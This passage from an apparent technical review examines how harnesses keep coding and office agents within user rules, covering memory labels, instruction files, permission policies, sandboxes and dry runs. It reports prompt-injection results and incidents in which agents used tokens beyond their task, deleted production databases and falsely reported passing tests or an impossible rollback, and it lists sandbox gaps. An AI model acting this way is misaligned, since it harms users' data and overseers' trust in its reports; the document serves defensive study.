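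The labels also worked when a model had to predict them. In a full pipeline, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the memories and acted on them. Qwen3.7-Max identified the message behind each memory, and code used that message to assign the label. Unauthorised actions fell from 59 of 350 cases to none, and the agent completed 140 tasks, up from 139. In the 70 cases reserved for the final test, unauthorised actions fell from ten to none, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. Labels therefore correct the misuse of stored claims with almost no loss in task success, but they can't recover claims the model failed to store, and the pipeline had kept only 256 of the 350 that users had made.

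A stored prohibition can be undone in the same way. Someone might write in a code comment that the billing freeze is over. If consolidation turns this into "the billing module may be edited again", the agent in the next session has no sign that the permission came from a comment and not from the user.

### Getting the rule back into the context

Automatic loading matters because agents often don't look for rules. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) cites a study in which coding agents rarely looked up a repository's contribution rules on their own. In Salle and colleagues' tests, saving the complete history to a file didn't improve task scores. A progress file works better if the instruction file tells the agent to read it first, because the agent then has a reason to open it after a restart.

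Memory stores have a harder problem because a search has to connect the rule to a task that may not mention it. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested a memory system on questions about facts that had changed over time, with DeepSeek-V4 Flash giving the answers. It answered 89% of questions correctly when they needed one stored fact from a short history, 4% when they needed several facts combined, and none with very long histories. The harder tests used at most 100 questions each and involved facts rather than rules, but the invoice task also requires the agent to combine two pieces of information, that the invoice code belongs to the billing module and that the billing module is off limits.

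A harness can always load the few rules whose absence would lead to serious damage, instead of relying on a search to find them. In effect, this moves them into an instruction file.

### Obeying the rule once it is visible

*AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing this condition alone, because its constraint tracker recorded every disclosed rule and showed the full list at every turn. In the benchmark, a model plans one of 307 household tasks, such as getting the wrinkles out of a suit. It learns of a constraint only after proposing a plan that breaks it, and then has to plan again. Some constraints concern the household, for instance that there is no iron, and others concern the user's preferences, such as avoiding tools that produce high heat. The main setting had about 20 of each kind per task.

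Without the tracker, ten models repeated violations they had already been told about, on average 0.3 times per task for household constraints and 0.5 times for user preferences. The conversations were short, averaging 4.5 to 6.4 turns depending on the model.

Liu and colleagues tested the tracker, which added a list of all constraints disclosed so far to each new prompt and removed the older copies, with four models. The share of tasks that ended in a plan satisfying every constraint typically rose by 5–15%. For three of the four models, the share in which the plan was also good enough to do the job rose by less than 3%. Most of their additional compliant plans were apparently poor, so remembering the constraints was only part of the difficulty for these models. In a separate test, when the models instead received feedback on the quality of their plans, they fixed some weaknesses but often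 broke constraints they had previously satisfied.

This is useful evidence for keeping a running list of rules, with two reservations. The full conversation stayed in the context, so the tracker could counter dilution but never had to restore deleted constraints. The tracker was also more accurate than a progress file is likely to be, because the benchmark supplied the constraints and the model didn't have to write them down.

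Gloaguen and colleagues ran the largest controlled test of instruction files. They tested four coding agents, each with a 2025 model, on 300 tasks from popular repositories and 138 from less-known repositories whose developers had written instruction files. The agents worked with no instruction file, with a model-generated file or, in the second group only, with the developers' file.

| Effect compared with no file | Task success | Cost |
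|---|---|---|
| Model-written file, popular repositories | −0.5% | +20% |
| Model-written file, less-known repositories | −2% | +23% |
| Developer-written file, less-known repositories | +2.4% | up to +19% |

None of the changes in task success was statistically significant. The extra cost came partly from agents following the files' instructions, which led them to run more tests and read more of the code. Agents used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Some of that difference may reflect which projects rely on uv. The uv instruction also tells agents to do something, and Gamage found that agents keep following such instructions better than prohibitions. GPT-5.2 took only about 13 steps per task, so the experiment provides little evidence about long runs.

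*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no measurable change in correctness across 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex, and ruled out an effect larger than 10 to 15 percentage points. The agents failed because they implemented features badly, which information about the repository couldn't fix. An unchanged success rate is acceptable if the file is meant to enforce rules rather than improve the code.

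However, following an instruction file can make an agent perform worse. Dhuri gave four coding agents small programming tasks with and without a 278-word rules file and checked the results with hidden tests. On these tasks, a rule to add idempotency keys, which let a system recognise a repeated request, conflicted with a rule to do exactly what the task asked. Three agents followed the task, and their scores moved by less than 2.5 percentage points. Codex CLI followed the rule about keys, and its score fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. It scored 100% with a neutral file of the same length, so the content of the rules caused the drop.

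Dhuri had not planned the conflict, and the hidden tests reflected one reading of the rules. Each task ran only once per condition, and the worst results came from four repositories. Still, in 11 of 36 steps, Codex CLI reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, when its own tests had passed but it had failed more than half of the hidden ones. A user who adds a rule to an instruction file may therefore get no warning that the rule contradicts the task.

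The same study tried to measure whether the file kept agents away from forbidden actions, such as using a blocked service or a destructive shortcut. A filter outside the model blocked and logged attempts, but there were only five in 90 steps, three without the file and two with it, which is too few to compare. All five came from OpenCode, an agent running a DeepSeek model. In one set of tasks, OpenCode used an access token found in the repository in all five runs without the file. With the file, it tried once in five runs, and the filter stopped it. This suggests the file had some effect but was not a reliable barrier. Saebo and colleagues' agents likewise broke rules from AGENTS.md more often as comments in the code argued against them.

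Most security rules in instruction files have no built-in control that can fully enforce them. In *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Yan (2026) searched 481 public CLAUDE.md files for words such as "never", "must" and "only". A model classified 870 of the resulting passages as security rules and checked whether Claude Code had a built-in control that could enforce each one without extra code. A control counted as a match only if it covered the whole rule, including any condition or required approval, without blocking many safe actions. For example, Claude Code can enforce "Do not run rails credentials" by blocking that command, but it has no match for "Never commit secrets or tokens" because no built-in control reads the contents of a commit.

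The model found a matching control for 16.6% of the security rules. Two security practitioners then independently labelled a sample of 180 passages and settled their disagreements, which gave a stricter estimate of 4.4%. Shah and Kathrotia base their statement that 84–96% of security rules lacked a matching control on these two figures. The 96% figure is better supported, since only 35% of the model's matches met the stricter standard. The rate also depends on the collection of files. In a second collection, the model found matches for 25.1% of the rules, though nobody checked those by hand.

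Yan did not run any agents, so the study can't show how often they break unenforced rules. It also left out protections that teams build themselves, such as automatic scans for passwords. The study does show that nearly all of these rules depend on the model's compliance unless somebody adds a check, and that a developer can't tell from the file which ones do. The billing rule is one of the easier ones to enforce, because a permission rule can name the folder that the agent may not edit.

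### Keeping the rule intact and up to date

An agent can edit its own progress file, and one with write access to a whole project can usually edit the instruction file too. Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness record a hash of every rule file it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does, so comparing it with the approved version's hash reveals any edit. In their implementation, logging and checking the loaded files took about 12.5 microseconds. A hash can't detect an entry that was hostile from the start, which is a greater danger for memory stores. Shah and Kathrotia cite a web agent that read a manipulated product page, saved its hidden instructions to memory and later recalled them on other websites.

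Even an unaltered rule can become outdated. Shah and Kathrotia also cite Zhou and colleagues' finding that an append-only memory, which keeps every entry, did worse than no memory after facts had reversed. In Zhou and colleagues' test, a simulated agent repeatedly chose a tool for a task and remembered what had worked. Then the right tool changed without notice. After the change, the agent succeeded 21.0% of the time with an append-only memory, 30.9% with no memory and 95.0% with a system that withdrew entries once new evidence contradicted them.

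Keeping everything is worse than keeping nothing when

ξ × η > b

where ξ is the chance that the search returns an outdated entry, η is the chance that the agent follows it, and b is the benefit from entries that are still correct. If the search returns an outdated entry 80% of the time and the agent follows it half the time, outdated entries spoil 40% of the answers. The correct entries would have to raise the success rate by at least 40 percentage points to make up for that.

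The result is weaker evidence about language models than it seems, because ordinary programs made the choices in this test. A language model might notice that two entries conflict or that one is old. In the test with DeepSeek-V4 Flash, the append-only memory gave 58.3% correct answers, compared with 89.0% for the system that withdrew entries. Outdated entries clearly hurt accuracy there too, but Zhou and colleagues don't report the model's accuracy without memory. Overwriting the old fact with the new one also reached 89.0%, so overwriting may be enough when a user states a change explicitly.

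There is much less evidence about outdated rules. Dhuri planned to test agents with a stale rule in the file but never ran that part. Zhou and colleagues' method would not transfer directly, because it withdraws an entry only after several contradictory results. If a user lifts the billing ban, the change should take effect immediately, even if the user says so only once. But if colleagues edit the billing module ten times without problems, the agent still doesn't have permission to edit it. A store therefore needs authority labels to handle changes safely.

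Someone has to remember to delete a rule from an instruction file when it no longer applies. The user can make this easier by noting who set the rule and when it ends, for example "do not touch the billing module until Maria confirms that the audit is finished". The agent can then ask Maria instead of guessing whether the ban still applies.

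## Permission scoping and sandboxing

Permission scoping and sandboxing enforce limits through ordinary code, whereas reminders, pinned rules and instruction files rely on the model to follow them. Permission scoping limits which tools an agent can call, and with which arguments and credentials. A sandbox is an isolated environment in which the operating system blocks a program from accessing files and networks outside a set boundary. Both apply least privilege, a long-standing principle of computer security that a program should get only the access its task requires.

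Scoping applies before a call runs, and a sandbox applies while it runs. If a coding agent asks to run a script that clears old log files, scoping determines whether the script may start. The sandbox then limits which files the script can delete, even if nobody could have predicted them from the command. However, scoping can distinguish two emails by their recipients, while a sandbox can usually detect only a connection to the same mail server.

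In the inbox incident, the agent had to read mail to suggest what to delete, but it didn't need a delete tool. If the harness had withheld the tool until Yue approved a list, the agent couldn't have deleted anything before then, even if it had lost the instruction or found a reason to ignore it.

### Turning a rule into code

A permission policy is a function that takes a proposed tool call and returns a decision:

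P(tool, arguments) → allow or block

The rule "send email only inside the company" becomes:

P(send_email, a) = allow, if every recipient in a.to, a.cc and a.bcc has an address at the company; otherwise block

The harness runs this function each time the model calls the email tool, before the email is sent. The function reads the recipients from the call and the company's domain from a settings file. It doesn't read the conversation, so the same call gets the same result at step 5 and step 500. Dilution, compaction and an agent's arguments for an exception therefore can't affect it.

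A harness could enforce many of the rules in the compaction experiments this way. For example, if it had run ConstraintRot's checking code before each call, it could have blocked the violations whether or not the summary preserved the policy.

A policy like this prevents violations only if three things are true:

1. The rule can be expressed as a test on tool calls.
2. Every route to the forbidden effect passes through the test.
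3. The agent can't widen its own rights.

The email rule is easy to write, but an agent may have other ways to send information out of the company. It could share a document with an outsider, invite an outsider to a meeting, or write to an internal mailing list that has outside members. If it can run shell commands, it could send mail without using the email tool. The developer has to write rules for each of these routes or block them by default. The agent must also be unable to edit the settings file that lists the company's domain.

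Some rules can't be expressed this way. Whether an edit follows "Make the smallest change that works" depends on what other edits the agent could have made. A function that receives only the proposed edit can't determine whether a smaller one would have worked, and finding out could take as much effort as the original task. A developer could instead block edits of more than 50 lines, but this would allow a 40-line change where two lines were enough and block a 60-line change that the task needed. Such rules still need reminders, or a reviewer who can judge the result.

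### What agent frameworks check by default

Developers often build agents with frameworks that handle tool calls for them. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public code of two widely used frameworks, LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, and of the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. The audit looked for code that checks a call's actual argument values after the model proposes it and refuses by default.

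All three limit which tools the agent can use, but none checks by default whether the values passed to those tools are authorised. They may check that an account number has the right format, but not that the money should go to that account. Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated this by giving LangChain a scripted call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account in a simulated payment system. LangChain ran the call, but the same call failed when it had to pass ScopeGate, a separate policy check that Mellafe Zuvic built.

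The demonstration shows how the framework handles a bad call but doesn't measure how often models make one. The audit cites a related test of 27 models, in which cheaper models attempted an unauthorised action in an average of 60% of attacks and flagship models in 19%. The audit also covers only the default settings of three products, and developers can add their own checks.

Developers can add checks on an agent's tool calls without rebuilding the framework. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) lists places in Claude Code, Cursor, LangChain and CrewAI where a developer can insert a check that must finish before the tool runs. For LangChain, it lists a callback, a function that the framework calls when a tool starts. However, Mellafe Zuvic found that LangChain's callbacks only observe calls and can't block them through their return value. Developers should therefore test that a refusal stops the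 tool from running.

The check itself can also have errors. An early version of ScopeGate compared each payment with a maximum amount but let through the value "not a number", which computers treat as neither larger nor smaller than any limit. The corrected version blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that could see why earlier attempts had failed. It also allowed all ten legitimate calls, but ten are too few to rule out a false refusal rate of up to about 31%.

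### Policies that follow the task

A fixed policy has to allow every tool that any of an agent's tasks might need, so the agent may have access to email even during tasks that don't require it. Shi, He and colleagues' *Progent* (2025) describes a system that writes a narrower policy for each task. A language model reads the user's request and lists the permitted tools and argument values, then ordinary code checks every call against the list and blocks any that don't match.

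In one Progent example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the agent may only search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails to be sent over Slack, a workplace chat service, so Progent's model proposes adding tools to read mail and post to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy narrows to let the agent post only to that person. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, but the policy includes no tool for sending email.

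The model that updates the policy could itself fall for the hidden instruction. Progent therefore uses a logic solver to compare each new policy P′ with the old policy P. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, the new policy takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

meaning that it allows nothing new. Any expansion needs approval, which can come from a person or from a preset rule. This protects against an agent widening its own rights, as long as the approver refuses the wrong expansions.

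Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel and banking tasks. In the benchmark's prompt injection attacks, an attacker hides instructions in the emails, files or web pages that the agent reads. With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these runs, every policy expansion was approved automatically. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, no AgentDojo attack succeeded, but the study assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness.

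Only 6% of the policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions, which suggests few interruptions, though this figure doesn't measure requests per task. The initial policy alone reduced attack success to 2.5%, so most of the benefit came from withholding tools that the user's request didn't require.

AC4A (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to resources such as a month in a calendar or a particular flight. In a demonstration, the user let an agent read the calendar for June 2026. When the agent tried to read July or create an event in June, AC4A blocked it. AC4A also enforced these permissions when the agent used a web browser, by covering the forbidden parts of the page before the agent saw them. Sharma and Grossman demonstrated this in case studies and did not measure violation rates or task success.

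*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu et al., 2026) presents SEAgent, which tracks where information has come from. Developers label each tool with attributes such as how sensitive it is and whether its output is trustworthy. One policy blocks sensitive actions once the agent has read unverified outside content. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 39.1% to zero.

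Ji and colleagues measured SEAgent's effect on ordinary work with another benchmark, API-Bank, where the share of correct tool calls fell from 73.0% to 68.3%. The decline came entirely from tasks with two tools, and the test couldn't show how much of it was due to blocked calls and how much to SEAgent's memory component. Without the memory component, SEAgent raised only two false alarms. But its usefulness on AgentDojo's own tasks is unknown, and a policy this broad could block a legitimate request to read an invoice on a web page and pay it.

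All these attack figures probably overstate how much scoping would reduce constraint erosion. A hidden instruction often calls for a tool the task doesn't need, which scoping can easily block, but an agent that forgets a rule may misuse a tool it does need. Once Yue had approved some deletions, for example, the agent would have needed the delete tool, and the policy would have had to list the approved emails one by one.

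When no rule applies, Progent blocks the call, while SEAgent allows it on the explicit assumption that agents overstep only when hostile text prompts them to. The inbox and Tokyo agents had no such prompt, so a policy that blocks by default is safer for them.

When Progent refuses a tool call, its default message to the agent ends with "Please try other tools or arguments and continue to finish the user task". This instruction helps an agent recover from an attack, but it could push an agent that can't finish the task within the rules to look for a way around them, as the more insistent harness did in Lee and colleagues' impossible tasks. As with reminders, the message could instead allow the agent to stop and report the conflict.

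### Blocked work and configuration effort

The stricter a policy is, the more legitimate work it interrupts. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) measured this trade-off by applying several versions of a policy to the same recorded AgentDojo runs. A language model wrote a plan from the user's request, listing the tools needed, some permitted arguments and sometimes the order of steps. Code then compared each recorded call with the plan, typically in about six microseconds.

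The strict version enforced all three parts of the plan. A looser version ignored the order of steps and let the agent freely read the user's own data, on the reasoning that reading is harmless unless the agent then changes or sends something. The table compares these results with those of Progent and SEAgent.

| Policy | Attack success (%) | Effect on legitimate work |
|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDojo | 39.9 → 1.0 | Task success about the same |
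| SEAgent, AgentDojo | 39.1 → 0 | Correct calls 73.0% → 68.3% on API-Bank |
| Shavit, strict version | 45.7 → 3.3 | 40% of tasks flagged |
| Shavit, looser version | 45.7 → 4.3 | 27.6% of tasks flagged |

Shavit also reports that the looser version blocks only 8.8% of legitimate tasks. That figure excludes calls that the policy flagged without blocking, but the attack figure counts those calls as stopped. Counting flagged calls as stopped in both cases raises the share of legitimate tasks stopped to 27.6%, which is the fairer comparison. When a second model reviewed the flagged calls, this share fell to 21.1%, and the model cleared none of the harmful calls.

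The reduction in task completion was small for Progent and large in Shavit's test, and the difference may come partly from the method. Shi and colleagues ran the agent live, so it could try something else after a refusal. Shavit replayed old logs, in which one flagged call counts against the whole task even if the agent could have recovered. Replay could also make a policy look safer than it is, since the agent can't look for a way around a block. The logs came from a 2024 version of GPT-4o, and when Shavit tried the attacks on a current agent, none succeeded even without a defence. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing policies than for predicting how today's models would behave.

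Limiting which tools an agent can use may be enough, without also checking the arguments and order of its tool calls. In Shavit's comparison, having a language model choose the tools for each task in advance cut attack success to 6.5% with no loss of legitimate work, and checking arguments and order added only a few points of protection. Shi and colleagues found that choosing tools in advance reduced task success, so its effect on legitimate work isn't settled.

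Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them current. Shavit sorted 69 tools by hand into those that only read the user's data and those that could do harm. For SEAgent, Ji and colleagues had a model label the tools and had people correct the labels. AC4A needs a mapping from each application's functions, or the elements of its web pages, to the resources they affect. Sharma and Grossman consider this its most significant practical limitation, because a redesigned page can make the mapping wrong. AC4A also can't easily express a limit such as "purchases under $200", while a policy that checks arguments can do so in one line.

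Having a model write Progent's task policies saves effort, but the model could miss a rule, as it could when extracting rules to pin. People can add fixed policies that the model can't override. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees are only as good as its handwritten policies, which are prone to error. This objection is fair for any policy system, but it matters less for a short list of rules about the most harmful actions, which a developer can test individually, than for a complete description of what an agent may do.

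During a long run, permissions can also remain in force after the agent no longer needs them. In AC4A, they last until someone removes them, so a user who lets the agent change one meeting on Tuesday may also be letting it delete another Tuesday meeting hours later. Permissions that expire after one use would prevent this, but the user would have to grant them more often.

### Rules that depend on earlier events

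"Don't delete anything until I confirm" can't be checked from a tool call alone, because the same deletion is forbidden before the confirmation and allowed after it. The policy needs a third input:

P(tool, arguments, history) → allow or block

A runtime monitor is a program that checks such rules against a record of events. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, wrote five general rules in a formal logic and applied them to recorded agent runs. Each rule requires an earlier approval for one type of risky action: deleting something, disabling a protection, moving money, sending data out or changing a device's settings. For deletions, the rule is:

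for every object x: if the agent deletes x, an approval for x must come earlier in the record

On AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o, the monitor flagged 70.1% of successful attacks, but also 36 of 123 legitimate runs (29.3%, 95% confidence interval 22.0% to 37.8%). In the banking tasks, it flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of legitimate runs.

The main reason was that AgentDojo's logs lack approvals and timestamps. The monitor therefore treated every payment as unapproved, including payments the user had asked for, and couldn't check rules such as "approved within the last 24 hours". Without this history, it could only flag risky types of action, which a keyword search would have done equally well, so the 29.3% is a poor estimate of how often a monitor would interrupt legitimate work if the harness recorded approvals properly. Nobody re-ran the agents, so the study also doesn't measure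 how many tasks would have failed.

For the inbox rule, the harness would have to record which emails the user approved for deletion, and when. Shah and Kathrotia propose storing approvals where the agent can't change them, along with a count of how often each has been used. An approval to delete 40 emails then couldn't be reused for another 40. The record must come from the user's input, because a monitor that searched the whole conversation might accept an approval the agent had written itself, as in one of the inbox sessions.

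Attackers can exploit the same weakness. Kekatos and colleagues also tested rules that check where a value, such as the account number for a payment, came from. One planted line of text defeated a simple version of this check in 94–99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Accepting only values tied to the lookup that returned them stopped the attack without adding false alarms.

### Claude Code's sandbox

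Policies on tool calls work poorly for shell commands, because a short command can start a program that does almost anything. A sandbox doesn't need to interpret the command. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced one for Claude Code with two boundaries. Commands can write only to the project folder unless the user allows more, and they can connect only to approved internet domains. The operating system enforces the file boundary, and all network traffic goes through a program outside the sandbox. Both boundaries also apply to any programs that a command starts.

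The sandbox needs to restrict both network and file access. An agent with open network access could send private files elsewhere, and one with unrestricted file access could change the system to escape the network limits.

Before it had a sandbox, Claude Code asked for permission before most commands, and people who see many requests may stop reading them closely. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. Much of that reduction follows from the design, because in one mode the harness automatically allows commands that run inside the sandbox. The announcement doesn't give the number of users or tasks, or compare violations or task success with and without the sandbox.

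The 84% figure is therefore good evidence of greater autonomy, but not of better compliance with rules. In automatic mode, the sandbox can even remove a safeguard, because a shell command can change project files without approval when the agent's file-editing tool would need it. If a user has told the agent not to touch the billing module inside the project folder, a shell command can still edit it unless the user has also blocked the module's folder.

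Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, part of the Claude Code documentation, describes several other gaps:

- By default, commands can read almost every file on the computer, including any passwords or tokens stored there.
- If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code displays a warning and runs commands without it, unless the user has changed a setting.
- When a command fails because of the sandbox, the agent may ask to run it outside. The user has to approve this, and an administrator can disable the option.
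- The network filter checks the name of the site but not the encrypted contents, so data can still leave through an approved site.
- Some common tools, including Docker, don't work inside the sandbox.

Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. File-editing tools, connections to outside services and hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain points) operate outside it. Anthropic therefore advises against relying on the sandbox alone for fully unattended runs and recommends running all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or a broader version of the sandbox.

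Even a sandboxed agent must not be able to write to the files that configure Claude Code. Otherwise, it could add a permission rule or a hook that takes effect outside the sandbox in the next session.

### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. According to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. It was working on a routine task in staging, a test copy of the service, when it found that its credentials didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data.

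The agent searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS used this token to add and remove web domains, but Railway accepted it for every operation, including deleting volumes. A single request deleted the production data in nine seconds, along with the backups, which were on the same volume. PocketOS later recovered the data.

Written rules did not stop the agent from deleting PocketOS's database. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* quotes the company's founder, Jer Crane, as saying that both Cursor's system rules and the project's own rules failed. Afterwards, the agent quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, a version-control tool, and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation is weak evidence of the cause because the agent wrote it after the event. If it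 is accurate, the agent may have misunderstood what it was deleting as well as ignored a rule, and a permission check could have blocked the deletion in either case.

The rule "never delete a storage volume" is specific enough to enforce in code, with a simple test on one type of request to Railway. The rule the agent quoted was narrower. It named git commands, so code that enforced it literally would have allowed this request.

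The main failure was that the agent could expand its own permissions. It had been given a staging task, but it read a file containing a token that let it delete production data. Railway's system checked only that the token was valid and required no further confirmation. A policy that covered only the agent's named tools might also have missed the deletion request if the agent sent it through a general-purpose shell command.

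A sandbox with Claude Code's default settings might not have prevented the deletion. The agent could still have read the token. The first connection to Railway would have required approval, but a developer might well have approved it, because work on the staging service could need the same connection. After that, the sandbox couldn't have distinguished a harmless request to Railway from a deletion.

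This request would have failed with a token that worked only for web domains, whatever the agent remembered or believed. Crane said that Railway gave no warning of how much the token could do. If a service doesn't offer narrow tokens, a developer can keep the real token out of the agent's reach. Anthropic does this for code repositories in the cloud version of Claude Code. The agent gets a limited credential, and a separate program checks each request, including which branch of the code it would change, before adding the real token.

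A similar program for Railway could have allowed changes to staging and refused any request to delete a production volume. Developers would have to build and maintain such a program for each service that lacks narrow tokens, so it makes sense to start with services whose credentials can delete production data.

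## Dry runs, staged actions and rollback

Permissions work best for actions that an agent should never take. But an agent whose job is to change a database needs permission to change it, and a check on the tool call often can't tell a good change from a disastrous one. A harness can show what an action would do before it takes effect, or undo the action afterwards. Either measure can limit the damage, whether the agent forgot a rule, ignored it or misunderstood a command.

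### When the real effect occurs

Five methods differ in when the real effect occurs and in what anyone can see before then:

- *Written plan*: the agent lists the steps it intends to take. The effect occurs when it carries them out, and it may depart from the plan.
- *Prediction*: a model estimates what an action would do. The effect occurs if the agent then goes ahead.
- *Dry run*: the target system computes what a command would change and shows the result. The effect occurs only when someone runs the command for real.
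- *Staged action*: the harness makes the change in a copy, or puts a message in an outbox. The effect occurs when the harness releases it.
- *Rollback*: the effect occurs at once, and the harness later restores a saved state, or checkpoint.

Suppose an agent plans to "remove logs older than 30 days", and a model predicts that this will affect about 200 files. A dry run could show that the command matches 48,000 files. Staging would delete those files only from a copy, while rollback would restore them after they had been deleted from the real folder.

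Some coding agents have a plan mode, in which the agent can read files but can't change anything until the user accepts its plan. If the harness enforces this by withholding tools, plan mode is a temporary form of permission scoping. Once the user accepts the plan, the agent gets its tools back, and the plan is only text in the context. To make the agent follow the plan, the harness would have to compare each later tool call with it, as in Shavit's tests.

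### Reversibility as a cost

Few actions are completely reversible or completely irreversible. The damage from a mistake, H, is the sum of the effort needed to restore the earlier state, the harm done in the meantime, and whatever is lost for good. H usually grows with time. A database column deleted a minute ago may be easy to restore from a backup, but after a week of new orders, restoring the same backup would erase those orders.

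If p is the chance that an action is a mistake, c the cost of previewing it, and m the share of mistakes that the preview misses, the expected costs are:

without a preview: p × H

with a preview: c + m × p × H

The table uses invented numbers, with a 1% chance of a mistake and a preview that costs $1 of someone's time and misses 20% of mistakes.

| Action | Cost of a mistake | Expected cost without preview | Expected cost with preview |
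|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file that has a checkpoint | $5 | $0.05 | $1.01 |
| Change a database that has a nightly backup | $10,000 | $100 | $21 |
| Email a confidential file to a customer | $50,000 | $500 | $101 |

In this example, a preview is worth running when a mistake would cost more than c / ((1 − m) × p), or $125. Good checkpoints lower the cost of a mistake, so they can increase an agent's autonomy. If a fresh snapshot cut the cost of a database mistake to $100, the agent could go ahead without a preview.

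These estimates should include the later work that depends on an action. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible step can limit which corrections remain possible for the rest of a workflow. An error may also become impossible to correct as soon as it is made. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) examined 30 recorded runs in which agents had made errors. In the nine runs where they could establish exactly when the error became impossible to correct, this happened at the erroneous action itself. Another 14 errors were still correctable at the end of the run. Rollback could help with those 14, but the nine called for prevention.

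### The argument for dry runs

A dry run prevents a harmful action if four things are true:

1. The preview matches the real effect.
2. The harm is visible in the preview.
3. Someone or something checks the preview and can stop the action.
4. Nothing relevant changes between the preview and the action.

How well dry runs, staged actions and rollback work depends on the task, which might be a database migration (a change to the structure of a database), a bulk file deletion or sending an email.

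A dry run matches the real action most closely for files. A command can list every file that fits a pattern, and the deletion will remove exactly those files if it works from that list. A migration tool can print the statements it would run, but the printout won't show that one of them will fail halfway because a row contains an unexpected value. Running the migration on a recent copy of the data would show this. An email preview shows the text and the addresses, but not who belongs to a mailing list or how the recipients will react.

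Many commands have no preview. Wu, Chang and colleagues found in *Crab* (2026) that shell commands made up 60% of tool calls in one set of agent runs. To find out what such a command would change, a harness often has to run it somewhere safe.

Even an accurate preview may not reveal the harm. One irreplaceable file is easy to miss in a list of 200. A migration preview may state clearly that a table will be dropped but look the same for a test database and a production database unless it names the target. Mass deletions are easier to spot. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports a developer's allegation, in a Reddit post that no longer exists, that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. A list that long would have been an obvious warning, and at that speed a person had little chance to intervene once the deletion started.

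Whether an email or chat message causes harm may depend on where its information came from. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads logs containing a secret key, summarises them and posts the summary to a Slack channel. Each step looks reasonable, but the summary may disclose the secret in a form that a keyword filter wouldn't recognise.

The check also has to come from outside the agent, because an agent under pressure can recognize a risk and proceed anyway. In a case from *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026), an agent making a group reservation noted that it would be safer to check with the provider first, then submitted the reservation before the provider had answered its question. Ordinary code can enforce simple limits, such as a maximum number of deletions or a ban on outside recipients. A person can assess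 more than these limits cover, but only by reading the preview carefully.

Finally, the preview can become outdated before the agent acts. Colleagues may add rows to the database, save new files that match the pattern, or join the mailing list. For files, the harness can delete only those that are on the approved list and haven't changed since. For a migration, it can block other changes until the work is done, though this causes some downtime. For an email, it can send to the addresses the user approved instead of to the list.

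### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent should make no further changes, but it deleted the production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked.

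Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones. He said the company was also working on a planning mode, in which users could discuss changes without risking their code. A planning mode can enforce a code freeze instead of relying on the agent to obey it, but only while the mode is switched on. Separate databases protect production even while the agent is building, as long as the agent has no credentials for production. The agent's false statement about the rollback is a reason for the harness, rather than the agent, to show users the available checkpoints.

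A year later, another agent treated a production database as a disposable test database. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) retells a developer's Reddit post about a personal web project. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the production database and let it run commands and fix problems on its own.

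The agent ran "prisma migrate diff", a command that compares two versions of a database's structure. To do this, Prisma can use a scratch database, which it wipes before rebuilding the structure from the project's saved migrations. The agent gave it the address of the production database instead. Prisma reset all 22 tables, erasing users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared because the saved migrations were too old to include them. The agent stopped a few minutes later and reported what it had done. Backups restored only part of the data, and the developer had to rebuild the rest from other sources.

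Comparing two structures is a common way to preview a migration, so a rule such as "always preview changes first" could have led to the same loss. The argument for dry runs therefore needs a fifth premise, that the preview itself does no harm. A harness can ensure this by giving the agent read-only access to production until someone approves the change. Prisma could not have wiped the database using a read-only credential. Antipov also recommends separate test databases, which would have limited the damage to data nobody needed.

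### Holding actions in a staging area

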